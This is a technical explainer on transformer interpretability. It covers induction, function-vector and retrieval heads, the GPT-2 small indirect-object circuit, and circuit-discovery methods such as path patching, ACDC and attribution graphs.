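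This is *key composition*, in which an earlier head's output enters a later head's keys. Let $E$ be the table of embeddings, with one row per token. Let $P$ be the attention matrix of the previous-token head and $M$ its OV circuit. After layer 1, the stream is $X = E + PEM$. If the induction head has the QK circuit $W_{QK} = W_QW_K^\top$ and its queries use only the embeddings, its scores before scaling are

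$$E\,W_{QK}\,X^\top = E\,W_{QK}\,E^\top + E\,(W_{QK}M^\top)\,E^\top P^\top.$$

The term $E\,W_{QK}\,E^\top$ compares the current token with the token at each position. In the other term, $P^\top$ shifts the keys by one place, so the term compares the current token with the token before each position. Elhage and colleagues write this term as $\text{Id} \otimes A^{h_{-1}} \otimes W$. The identity means the query takes in nothing from other positions, $A^{h_{-1}}$ is the previous-token pattern, and $W$ compares the two tokens. For an induction head, $W$ has to give a high score when the two tokens are the same.

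Suppose that a match scores 5, everything else scores 0, and the text begins with a special start token. From the final "blue", the induction head's attention is:

| Position | Token | Preceding token in the key | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | start | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | blue | start | 0 | 0.007 |
| 3 | kite | blue | 5 | 0.967 |
| 4 | red | kite | 0 | 0.007 |
| 5 | ball | red | 0 | 0.007 |
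| 6 | blue | ball | 0 | 0.007 |

A model with only one attention layer can't look up which word followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, because its keys come straight from the embeddings. To continue the pattern, the model should predict "kite" after "blue kite red ball blue" and "ball" after "red kite blue ball blue". But "kite", "ball" and the final "blue" are at the same positions in both texts, so a layer-1 head gives "kite" and "ball" the same scores in both and can't favor whichever one came after "blue".

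One-layer models also copy, but more crudely. In the one that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads mainly raised the probability of the tokens they attended to, which were words that often follow the current word in general. The closest these heads came to induction depended on how the tokenizer splits words. "Ralph" is usually one token, but without a space before it, it splits into "R" and "alph". A head at "R" can attend to an earlier "Ralph" token and predict "alph", because that single token contains both the text to match and the text to predict.

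Two checks support the account of the two-layer model. First, the induction heads kept working on random tokens repeated in the same order, where ordinary word statistics are no help. Second, in every induction head, the eigenvalues of both the comparison matrix and the OV circuit were overwhelmingly positive, which roughly means that tokens match themselves and raise their own probability. A minor later correction showed that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that reads the last several tokens. A software bug had left this connection out of the original diagram of how the heads combine.

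GPT-2 appears to have another way of finding the token after the first "blue". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier head at the second "blue" that reads the first "blue" and copies its position. The induction head then uses that position, moved forward by one, in its query. This requires position information in the residual stream, which models with rotary encodings don't add. GPT-2 small also uses induction heads in the circuit that picks the right name in a sentence.

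### The hop that chooses where to read

In the example, the induction head in layer 2 moves "kite" to the final position in one hop. It attends to "kite" only because a hop in layer 1 already moved information about the earlier "blue" to the position of "kite".

If we change the first "blue" to "green" but hold all the attention weights fixed, the induction head still puts 0.967 of its attention on "kite", so the model still predicts "kite". If the model recomputes its weights, no key matches and it no longer makes that prediction. Any method that freezes the weights therefore misses the prediction's dependence on the first "blue". Rollout might still give the first "blue" a high score, since strong weights lead from it to "kite" and from "kite" to the end. That score would be right by accident, because rollout treats "blue" as content that travels the whole route, while the induction head's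 OV circuit doesn't need to move "blue".

An experiment in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) shows how much we can miss by measuring only heads' direct effects on the output. A two-layer transformer learned to label an item by copying the label of a matching example, with 99.99% accuracy. The experimenters saved layer 2's attention patterns and values from a normal run, then removed the outputs of the layer-1 heads while keeping those patterns and values fixed. Accuracy fell only to 99.98%, so the layer-1 heads had almost no direct effect on accuracy, even though the induction circuit depends on them.

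Elhage and colleagues got a similar result in their own two-layer model. When they froze its attention patterns, paths through the values of two heads did little to reduce the prediction error. They warned that this test does not measure the effect of key or query composition.

Gradients can also miss the dependence, even though they don't freeze the weights. A small change in a score changes its own attention weight $w$ by $w(1-w)$ times as much. This factor is 0.25 when $w$ is one half, but only 0.03 for the weight of 0.967 in the table, and it would be about 0.0002 if a match scored 10 instead of 5. As an induction head's weight on "kite" approaches 1, the gradient therefore attributes less to the "blue" that caused the head to attend there.

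### A sudden change in training

*In-context learning* is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the difference in prediction loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. They defined an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the predicted probability of that token as the next one.

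Induction heads and in-context learning developed together across 34 models. Early in training, usually between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, in-context learning rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as near the start. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

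The changes in individual predictions are also consistent with copying from earlier text. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, the model got much better at finishing "Dursleys" when the name had already appeared. It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Timing alone can't show that one thing causes the other, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. They let each head mix the key at a position with the key just before it:

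$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}.$$

The model learns $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing share between 0 and 1. The mixing gives a head the shifted key that a previous-token head would otherwise have to supply. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. The change could also have helped other mechanisms that depend on the preceding token, but the result matches the induction account's prediction.

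How soon an induction head appears during training also depends on the training texts. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that, in a simplified model and task, the time until one appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length would make it take about four times as long.

### How much the evidence weakens with size

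The most direct way to test how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning is to remove them. Olsson and colleagues found that this eliminated almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models. It also reduced in-context learning in small models with MLPs, but interactions between attention and MLPs make it harder to say how much of it the induction heads account for. They did not run this test on the full-size models.

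For large models, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" relies on a few examples and on evidence that induction heads formed at about the same point in training as in-context learning improved. It had only about 15 snapshots of each model with which to check that timing. In a 13-billion-parameter model, one head that met the definition of an induction head also worked across English, French and German versions of a sentence, attending to the word that should come next. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1", where the number stood for a combination of month or color with animal or fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category, even though the words differed. These heads may match on meaning with the same mechanism that matches identical tokens. The examples show what some induction heads can do, but not how much of in-context learning depends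 on them.

Olsson and colleagues thought the most compelling alternative was that many forms of composition appear at the same time. The bump would then mark when heads in different layers begin to work together, and induction heads would be the easiest example to recognize. Large models have more heads available for the other forms. The flat score after the bump doesn't settle this either, because the model keeps getting better at predicting the 50th token and may need new mechanisms to keep the gap at 0.4 nats.

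### Function-vector heads

Copying can't explain everything that models learn from a prompt. For the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, up:", the answer is "down", which isn't in the prompt. Todd et al. and Hendel et al. separately found that a model can represent such a task as a single vector, called the *function vector*. Adding the vector for antonyms to the model's activations can make it produce antonyms even when the prompt contains no examples. The attention heads that write this vector are called *function-vector heads*.

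Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score a head $a$, they averaged its output over normal prompts for a task and inserted that average $\bar a$ into a prompt $\tilde p$ whose example answers were shuffled. The score is the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer $y$:

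$$S = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y].$$

Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by an induction score based on attention to repeated random tokens. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups. But a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and a typical induction head ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Removing heads with high induction scores could therefore also remove some of the function-vector mechanism. To separate the two effects, they removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse.

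With ten examples in the prompt, removing function-vector heads badly hurt accuracy on 19 tasks. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random ones. In the smallest model, function-vector heads and induction heads mattered about equally. Olsson and colleagues had used a different measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models of 345 million parameters or more, though their lead shrank as model size increased.

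Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from using one name for two abilities. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split in three further models. The harm from removing function-vector heads appeared early in a text and then leveled off, while the harm from removing induction heads kept growing with position. This makes sense if induction heads benefit from more text to match against. Models that had gained layers during training, or ran the same layers repeatedly, depended more on induction heads than the ordinary model did.

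The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads. They are selected for improving answers on tasks with examples, and the ablation measures nearly the same thing, although Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks for selection and testing. Induction heads are selected by where they attend in random text. Leaving heads that rank high on both measures out of the ablation also keeps some that may be useful because they perform induction. The safest conclusion is that large models can do these tasks without their purely copying heads.

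*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selected heads in three Pythia models by how strongly they respond to the example answers, and found that some of them work against the correct prediction. Removing a whole group therefore measures only the net effect of its helpful and harmful heads. Induction heads can also hurt performance. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that removing three of them improved Llama 3.1 8B's performance on tasks built on surface patterns such as repetition.

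The two mechanisms are also not fully separate. Yin and Steinhardt saw many function-vector heads begin training as induction heads and change later, but never the reverse. They suggest that induction helps the model learn the more abstract function-vector mechanism. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes an intermediate mechanism in models given sums whose answers are all one too high, such as "2 + 2 = 5". At the equals sign, heads arranged much like an induction circuit write "add one" instead of the copied token that an ordinary induction head would write. Each head supplies a different part of the function, and only their combined output adds one to every digit.

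A function vector may supply the rule for a task but still need other heads to copy the answer from the prompt. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B on the pattern ABA, where the third item repeats the first. With no examples, the model was right 1% of the time. Adding the function vector at the last position raised this to 86%, while random vectors of the same length gave 0.5%. With the function vector still added, disabling nine heads that fetch the required token reduced accuracy to 13%.

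### Retrieval heads in long texts

An induction head needs an earlier copy of the current token. A question about a long document often lacks this cue, since its wording may not match the sentence that contains the answer. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that copy the answer without this cue. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in unrelated text and asked a question that the model could answer only from that sentence.

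As the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if the position it attends to most is in the needle and holds the same token that the model is writing. If $k$ is the set of needle tokens and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ copies in this sense, its *retrieval score* is

$$\frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}.$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, using three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and ten needle positions within the text. They call a head a retrieval head if its average exceeds 0.1.

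Only 3–6% of heads qualified as retrieval heads, in models from four families with 6 to 34 billion parameters and in one mixture-of-experts model. Between 45% and 73% of heads never copied a needle token. Some retrieval heads responded only to certain phrases, but a few were active in every test, including 12 in a version of Llama 2 7B trained on texts of 80,000 tokens. The original Llama 2, trained on much shorter texts, already had largely the same retrieval heads. Heads' scores correlated at more than 0.8 between related models like these, but at less than 0.1 between models from different families. Training on longer texts seems to extend the range of existing heads more than it creates new ones.

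Once the answer is under way, the score doesn't distinguish retrieval heads from induction heads. Suppose the needle contains the answer "a sandwich in Dolores Park". After the model writes "a", an ordinary induction head would attend to "sandwich" and get full credit. The model needs to use the question to find the needle only for the first few tokens. The score also misses heads that help a model paraphrase an answer. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), which aims to improve long-text models through retrieval heads, still identifies them in the same way.

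Ablation gives better evidence that the heads matter. On new needles, disabling the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, brought every model's score below 50, while disabling random heads did much less. When only the strongest retrieval heads were disabled, a model might recall part of the needle, such as the sandwich but not the park, and when more were disabled, it made up a fluent answer. When models made up answers with no heads disabled, the retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token, the attention sink.

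Wu and colleagues then tested Mistral 7B on more realistic tasks. On questions about recent news articles, disabling retrieval heads lowered the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, by 9.2% in one setting and 23.1% in another. Disabling random heads made no significant difference.

Disabling retrieval heads significantly worsened the model's step-by-step answers to math problems, general-knowledge questions and questions that combine several facts, but it barely affected direct answers. In the failures, the model overlooked important information in the question. Wu and colleagues explain the difference by saying that direct answers rely on knowledge stored in the MLPs. That is plausible for general knowledge, but less so for a math problem whose numbers appear only in the prompt. A small model may already do so badly on direct answers to such problems that its accuracy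 can't fall much further.

These experiments disable a head at every position, so they don't show that the last position must read the needle directly. Blocking only attention from the answer to the needle would test the one-hop route that RIFT found in short lookups.

### Copying through compressed attention

A model can copy text from far back only if it still stores that text's keys and values. Wu and colleagues argue that some methods for shrinking this store make models less factual because they discard what retrieval heads need to read. One such method keeps only the first few tokens and a window of recent ones, so no head can attend directly to text that falls between them.

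*Multi-head latent attention*, which DeepSeek introduced, keeps an entry for every token but makes each one smaller. All the heads in a layer compute their keys and values from one short shared vector, and the model handles position separately. *Through the Bottleneck* (S, Sojitra and Chauhan, 2026) examines a 24-layer, 114-million-parameter model of this type. The model needs 81% less memory for stored keys and values than standard attention.

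For copying by induction, the shared vector at the position of "kite" has to contain both "blue" for the key and "kite" for the value. At layer 12, a simple classifier could identify the current token 73% of the time from the shared vector, compared with 97% from the full residual stream. S and colleagues didn't test whether the shared vector also contained the preceding token.

All five induction heads the researchers detected were in layer 12, and the strongest previous-token heads were in earlier layers, as the mechanism requires. The researchers suggest that sharing one compressed vector pushes induction heads into the same layer, since Olsson and colleagues had found them spread over several layers. But they didn't train a matching model with standard attention, so the clustering could come from the model's size or its training data. The induction heads were also weak, with induction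 scores of 0.19 to 0.25, while the best previous-token heads scored above 0.94. The researchers didn't remove the induction heads to see whether copying failed, and they tested only on 64-token passages from children's stories.

The study didn't look for retrieval heads. Copying may be harder for these heads in models such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where some layers compress 128 tokens into one entry. A head that reads such an entry receives a mixture of those tokens, which may be enough to locate a passage but is a poor source for copying it word for word.

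## The circuit that picks the right name in GPT-2 small

Induction heads also take part in a task that goes beyond pattern completion. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small predicts this name. The model, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the 144 heads are mainly responsible for the prediction. Researchers call a set of components responsible for one behavior a *circuit*.

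The main measure was the *logit difference*, the logit for the right name minus the logit for the wrong one. Logits are the scores that softmax turns into probabilities for the next token. The logit for "Mary" exceeded the logit for "John" by 3.56 on average, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, perhaps because its test required more than ranking the right name above the wrong one.

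### From "John" to "Mary", position by position

The circuit has seven classes of heads. The table counts layers from 0, as Wang and colleagues do.

| Class | Heads | Layers | Position that reads | Position it mostly reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | 2, 4 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | 0, 3 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 4 | 5, 6 | second "John" | "went" |
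| S-inhibition | 4 | 7, 8 | final "to" | second "John" |
| Name-mover | 3 | 9, 10 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | 2 | 10, 11 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | 9–11 | final "to" | varies |

With one token per word and one for the comma, "Mary" is at position 2, the first "John" at 4, "went" at 5, the second "John" at 10 and the final "to" at 14. At position 10, duplicate-token heads read the earlier "John" and record that the name is a repeat. Induction heads at the same position read "went", because a previous-token head has marked it as the word that followed "John". An induction head normally makes the word it reads more likely to come next, but in this circuit its output also signals that "John" has already appeared, and where.

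The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) bring this information to position 14. They give the second "John" an average attention weight of 0.51. Their output there enters the queries of the name-mover heads and makes those heads attend less to "John". The name movers put an average weight of 0.59 on "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The content of the answer therefore makes one hop, from position 2 to position 14. The signal that steers the name movers makes two hops through the duplicate-token heads (4 to 10 to 14) or three through the induction heads (4 to 5 to 10 to 14). The first of those three hops also steers attention, since it determines where the induction head reads.

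If the second "John" became "Mary", the right answer would change to "John". But if we held all the attention weights fixed, the name movers would still read position 2 and the model would still answer "Mary".

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the prediction, looking first for heads that affect it directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. They developed *path patching* to separate direct effects from indirect ones. Ordinary activation patching doesn't separate them, because a change to one head also changes every later head that uses its output.

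The method needs a second sentence with the same structure and three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". This sentence has no repeated name and so no single right answer. To test whether some head $h$ directly affects the queries of the name movers, one proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on both sentences and save all the activations.
2. Run it on the original sentence again, but replace the output of $h$ with its output from the Alice sentence. Hold every other attention head at its original output, and recompute the MLPs and normalization. Save the queries that the name movers would compute from the result.
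3. Run the original sentence once more with $h$ back to normal, and insert only the saved queries. Compute everything after them as usual and record the change in logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks any influence that $h$ has on the name movers through a third head, but a "direct" path can still pass through MLPs. Wang and colleagues averaged the change over more than 200 pairs of sentences. The receiver can also be a head's keys or values, or the final vector from which the model computes its prediction.

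With the final vector as receiver, patching three heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9) greatly reduced the logit difference. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the vector at a name after the first MLP, multiplied it by each head's OV circuit as if the head had attended only to that name, and converted the result into a prediction. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

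Four heads in layers 7 and 8, called S-inhibition heads, had the largest effects through the name movers' queries. Patching all four at once moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" toward the first "John". Further patching showed that the S-inhibition heads depend mostly on the values they read at the second "John", and tracing those values back led to the duplicate-token and induction heads.

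### What the steering signal contains

The S-inhibition heads could make the name movers attend less to the word "John", or less to the position where "John" first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated these two effects by patching in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. If the altered sentence swaps "Mary" and the first "John", the heads' output still contains the right name to avoid but the wrong position. If the altered sentence has different names in the same positions, the output contains the right position but an irrelevant name. The table shows the logit difference after each change.

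| Name in the signal | Correct place | Swapped place |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Swapped | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A negative number means that the model prefers "John". A simple sum fits all six results fairly well:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}.$$

$S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the correct position and −1 for the swapped one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the correct name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the swapped one. The position matters more than twice as much as the name.

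The signal about place comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Replacing their outputs with ones that indicated the wrong place caused at least 88% of the drop produced by patching the S-inhibition heads. Replacing them with outputs for different names in the same places caused less than 8% of that drop.

Wang and colleagues compare this signal to a pointer, since it gives the location of a piece of information instead of a copy. They suspect it encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John", because lengthening the beginning of the sentence barely changed the logit difference. But "and" joins the two names in all their templates, so the result would have been the same if the signal meant "the name after 'and'".

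### Backup and negative heads

When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads in the last three layers took over. Wang and colleagues selected eight of these heads that had an effect above a 2% threshold and did not belong to another class, and called them backup name movers. Only four behave much like the ordinary name movers. Two others copy both names equally, and one attends more to the first "John" and copies that. Wang and colleagues suspect that *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network during training, taught the model to tolerate missing heads, but they did not test this.

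The negative name movers also attend to "Mary", but they make the model less likely to predict it. They may keep the model from being too confident, because training heavily penalizes confident mistakes. After the knockout, these heads lowered the probability of "Mary" less, and one of them began to raise it, which also contributed to the recovery.

The small drop after the knockout is therefore misleading, because the name movers are among the heads with the largest direct effect when no heads are disabled.

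### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues disabled every head outside it by replacing the head's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. They computed a separate average for each sentence template to preserve grammatical information. They also treated each head separately at each position, and the circuit contains only 1.1% of these head-position pairs.

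Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference of the full model and $F(C)$ that of the circuit. *Faithfulness* measures how close the two are. The gap $|F(M)-F(C)|$ was 0.46, and the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

A faithful circuit can still leave out important parts. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit with only one of them would be perfectly faithful. *Completeness* therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same heads. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit,

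$$|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small. In the example, removing the one mechanism in the circuit leaves it with nothing, while the full model still has the other.

There are too many sets to test them all. The gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but when Wang and colleagues searched for sets that would make the gap large, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore fails the hardest version of this test. The sets that caused the failure mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

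*Minimality* asks whether every head is needed. For each head $v$ there should be some set $K$ such that removing $v$ as well as $K$ makes a clear difference:

$$|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\})) - F(C\setminus K)|.$$

Every head passed, but the test was easy to pass because some heads needed to change the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value, and because the researchers could choose a different $K$ for each head.

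A circuit can score well on faithfulness and still be incomplete. A simpler circuit of 13 heads left out the backup and negative name movers and included only the clearest of the duplicate-token and induction heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46, but random knockouts revealed its incompleteness much more easily. The targeted search found equally large failures in both circuits.

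Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design inputs that make the model choose the wrong name. If the model avoids names that appear twice, then repeating "Mary", the correct answer, should cause errors. When they put a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and the gift, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time. When the middle sentence repeated "John" instead, it did so only 0.4% of the time. This supports the account of duplicate detection, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

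The largest gap in the explanation is the role of the MLPs. The model could still do the task when any single MLP after the first was disabled, but not when all of those later MLPs were disabled together. In GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, a small set of heads also affected the answer directly, but some of them attended to neither name.

### Doubts about the scores

The faithfulness score compares average logit differences, so errors on different sentences can cancel. A circuit with logit differences of 7 and 0 on two sentences would match the average of a model with 3.5 on both, even though the circuit favors neither name on the second sentence.

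Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out another weakness of logit differences. A circuit can score higher than the whole model, for example by leaving out the negative heads, and such a circuit can't be an accurate description of the model. When they searched for circuits that maximized the logit difference on this task, some reached values over 15.

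They recommend the *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical, so a circuit can't improve its score by doing better than the model. The KL divergence between the name circuit and GPT-2 small was 0.44.

The faithfulness score also depends on how one runs the circuit. In their version, which allowed only specified connections between heads and used 50 sentences from one template, the logit difference was 3.24 for the circuit and 4.11 for the model, so the circuit kept 79% of the model's difference, compared with 87% in the original test.

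### Automating the search

Wang and colleagues chose each round of patching by hand. Conmy and colleagues automated this part of the work with an algorithm called ACDC, which treats the model as a graph of heads and MLPs connected by edges. It starts at the output and tries removing each incoming edge, which means replacing what passes along it with the value from a sentence with unrelated names. If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the graph so far and $H_{\text{new}}$ the graph without the edge, ACDC deletes the edge for good when

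$$D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau.$$

The threshold $\tau$ sets how much each deletion may change the predictions. The algorithm then moves back to earlier components and repeats the test.

On the name task, one run of ACDC took 8 minutes on a single graphics processor and kept nine heads, which are enough to do the task. All nine belong to the 26-head circuit, but the run missed the negative name movers. ACDC found them at a much lower threshold, where it kept 443 of 32,923 edges, but it also kept many heads that Wang and colleagues had not identified.

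Redundancy is a problem for this kind of search. If either of two edges is enough to produce the behavior, ACDC can delete the first one it tests and will then keep the second, so the resulting circuit depends on the order of the tests.

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with Subnetwork Probing, which learns by gradient descent which components to keep, and with a gradient-based ranking of components. They measured each method's agreement with the hand-made circuit by the area under a curve that plots correctly recovered edges against false ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is about chance.

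| Setup on the name task | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | Gradient ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, values from other sentences | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Logit difference, values from other sentences | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| KL divergence, values set to zero | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.79 |

ACDC was the best method in one setup and close to chance in two others, so its results depend heavily on the setup. The hand-made circuit used as the standard of comparison is also doubtful. To turn it into a list of edges, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one class to every head in the next wherever the original diagram linked the two classes. This gave 1,041 edges, many of which nobody had tested individually. Conmy and colleagues warn that such circuits probably contain unnecessary edges and lack some important ones.

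### Tracing routes without patching

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, use no interventions. They start at the final vector from which the model makes its prediction and split it into the vectors that were added to produce it. The ALTI rule credits each of these vectors according to how close it is to the whole sum. The method keeps the vectors whose share of the credit is above a threshold, moves back to the positions they came from, and repeats. It applies the rule to each head separately and includes the MLPs, which the original ALTI left out.

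Ferrando and Voita's method needs only one run of the model. It took 5 seconds on a batch of 50 name sentences, compared with the 8 minutes that Conmy and colleagues reported for ACDC. Ferrando and Voita describe their method as about 100 times faster.

Ferrando and Voita show agreement with the patching circuit by plotting how often each head appears in the routes, rather than giving one overlap score. The routes consisted largely of heads that Wang and colleagues had found, plus several others that appeared in almost every sentence. Most of these extra heads were generic. They were equally active in the name sentences and in sentences about three different people, so they dropped out when Ferrando and Voita took the difference between the two. The previous-token heads were also important in both kinds of sentence, so they are part of the circuit but not specific to it.

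This disagreement arises partly because the two methods measure different things. Patching finds what the model needs for one sentence but not for the contrasting one, while the routes include whatever contributed to the prediction. Ferrando and Voita argue that patching is fragile because someone has to choose the contrasting sentence. Their example is a task in which the model continues "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41.

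Earlier patching work used start years ending in "01" as the contrast. In Ferrando and Voita's routes, the heads for comparing numbers were just as active for "01" as for later years, probably because the model still has to rule out "00". They were less active when the contrast ended in "00". Ferrando and Voita measured this with their own scores and did not repeat the patching, so their results show that the contrast matters but not how much the patching circuit would change.

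The routes also hold attention weights fixed. An S-inhibition head can still appear in them because it writes to the final position and may make up a large part of the vector there. But the graph represents the head's output as content on the way to the prediction and doesn't show that the head works through the name movers' queries.

### Circuits that distinguish positions

ACDC normally tests each edge once for the whole sentence, although Wang and colleagues had found that the duplicate-token heads matter at the second "John" and the S-inhibition heads at the final "to". *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors caused by combining positions. An edge that helps at one position and hurts at another can get a total score near zero. An edge with small effects at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single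 position.

Both errors affect which edges rank in the top 1% on the name task in GPT-2 small. Preventing positive and negative scores from canceling changed 17.1% of those edges, and scoring each edge by its strongest position instead of its total changed 17.5%. Repeating the same ranking on different sentences changed only about 4%.

Their method, PEAP, gives separate scores to the connections between positions. A head at position $t$ has three kinds of connection: the value and the key at each position it can read, and its own query. To score one of them, PEAP replaces that vector with the one from a contrasting sentence and recalculates the head's output, including its attention weights. If the output changes from $z$ to $z^*$, the score is

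$$(z^*-z)^\top\,\nabla_z M,$$

where $M$ is the measure of performance, such as the logit difference, and the gradient $\nabla_z M$ estimates how it responds to the head's output.

A value score therefore reflects what information the head moves, while key and query scores reflect where it reads from. Recalculating the attention weights also avoids the near-zero gradients that occur when a head puts almost all its attention on one token. The estimate of how the head's output affects the answer is still approximate.

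Averaging the scores across sentences requires positions that correspond from one sentence to the next. Wang and colleagues matched positions by labeling five key tokens by hand. Haklay and colleagues divide each sentence into labeled spans, so that "war" and "Black Plague" can both count as the subject. They use a language model to choose the labels, and the labels improved when they told it which tokens most affected the answer.

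Each circuit was scored by how often it predicted the same token as the full model. In GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, position-aware circuits reached high agreement with far fewer edges than circuits that ignored position. On the name task in Llama, automatic labels did slightly better than labels people had designed for GPT-2, which suggests that Llama solves the task somewhat differently.

The spans must come in the same order in every sentence, so a single circuit that uses labels such as "subject" and "indirect object" can't cover both "When Mary and John" and "When John and Mary", even if the model uses the same heads for both.

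### Attribution graphs

A head or an MLP can do several unrelated jobs, so a circuit made of whole components may still be hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) use finer units called *features*. They train a substitute for the MLPs in which only a few features are active at a time, and these features often correspond to recognizable concepts. An *attribution graph* then shows how the features active on one prompt contribute to each other and to the answer.

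To make these contributions add up exactly, they hold the attention patterns and the normalization factors at their values from the original run. The strength of an edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is then

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source feature is and $w_{s\to t}$ sums all the routes between the two through the residual stream and the OV circuits of attention heads. Pruning typically cuts the number of features and other nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the explained behavior.

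Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which an 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each supplying a letter. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph leaves out.

In the names sentence, such a graph would also miss how the second "John" affects the name movers' queries, and so would not show why the model picks "Mary".

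The substitute is also imperfect. In the 18-layer model, its largest version predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues add a correction for each prompt that makes the outputs match exactly, but the two models could still reach the same output in different ways, so the researchers also change features in the original model and check whether the effects agree with the graph. The effects generally agreed, with some exceptions.

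### Why a head attends where it does

Kamath and colleagues added an explanation of the attention patterns to these graphs later in 2025. A score depends on a query vector and a key vector, so if each is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair. If the reading position $i$ has features $f_s$ with activity $a_s$, and position $j$ has features $g_t$ with activity $b_t$, then before scaling

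$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_{s,t} a_s b_t\; f_s\,W_QW_K^\top\,g_t^\top.$$

In a name mover head, we would expect a positive term in the attention score between "a name belongs here" at the final "to" and "this is a name" at both "Mary" and "John". A negative term between "avoid John" and "this is John" would lower the score only for "John". These terms explain the score for one pair of positions, but the attention weight also depends on the scores for all the other positions.

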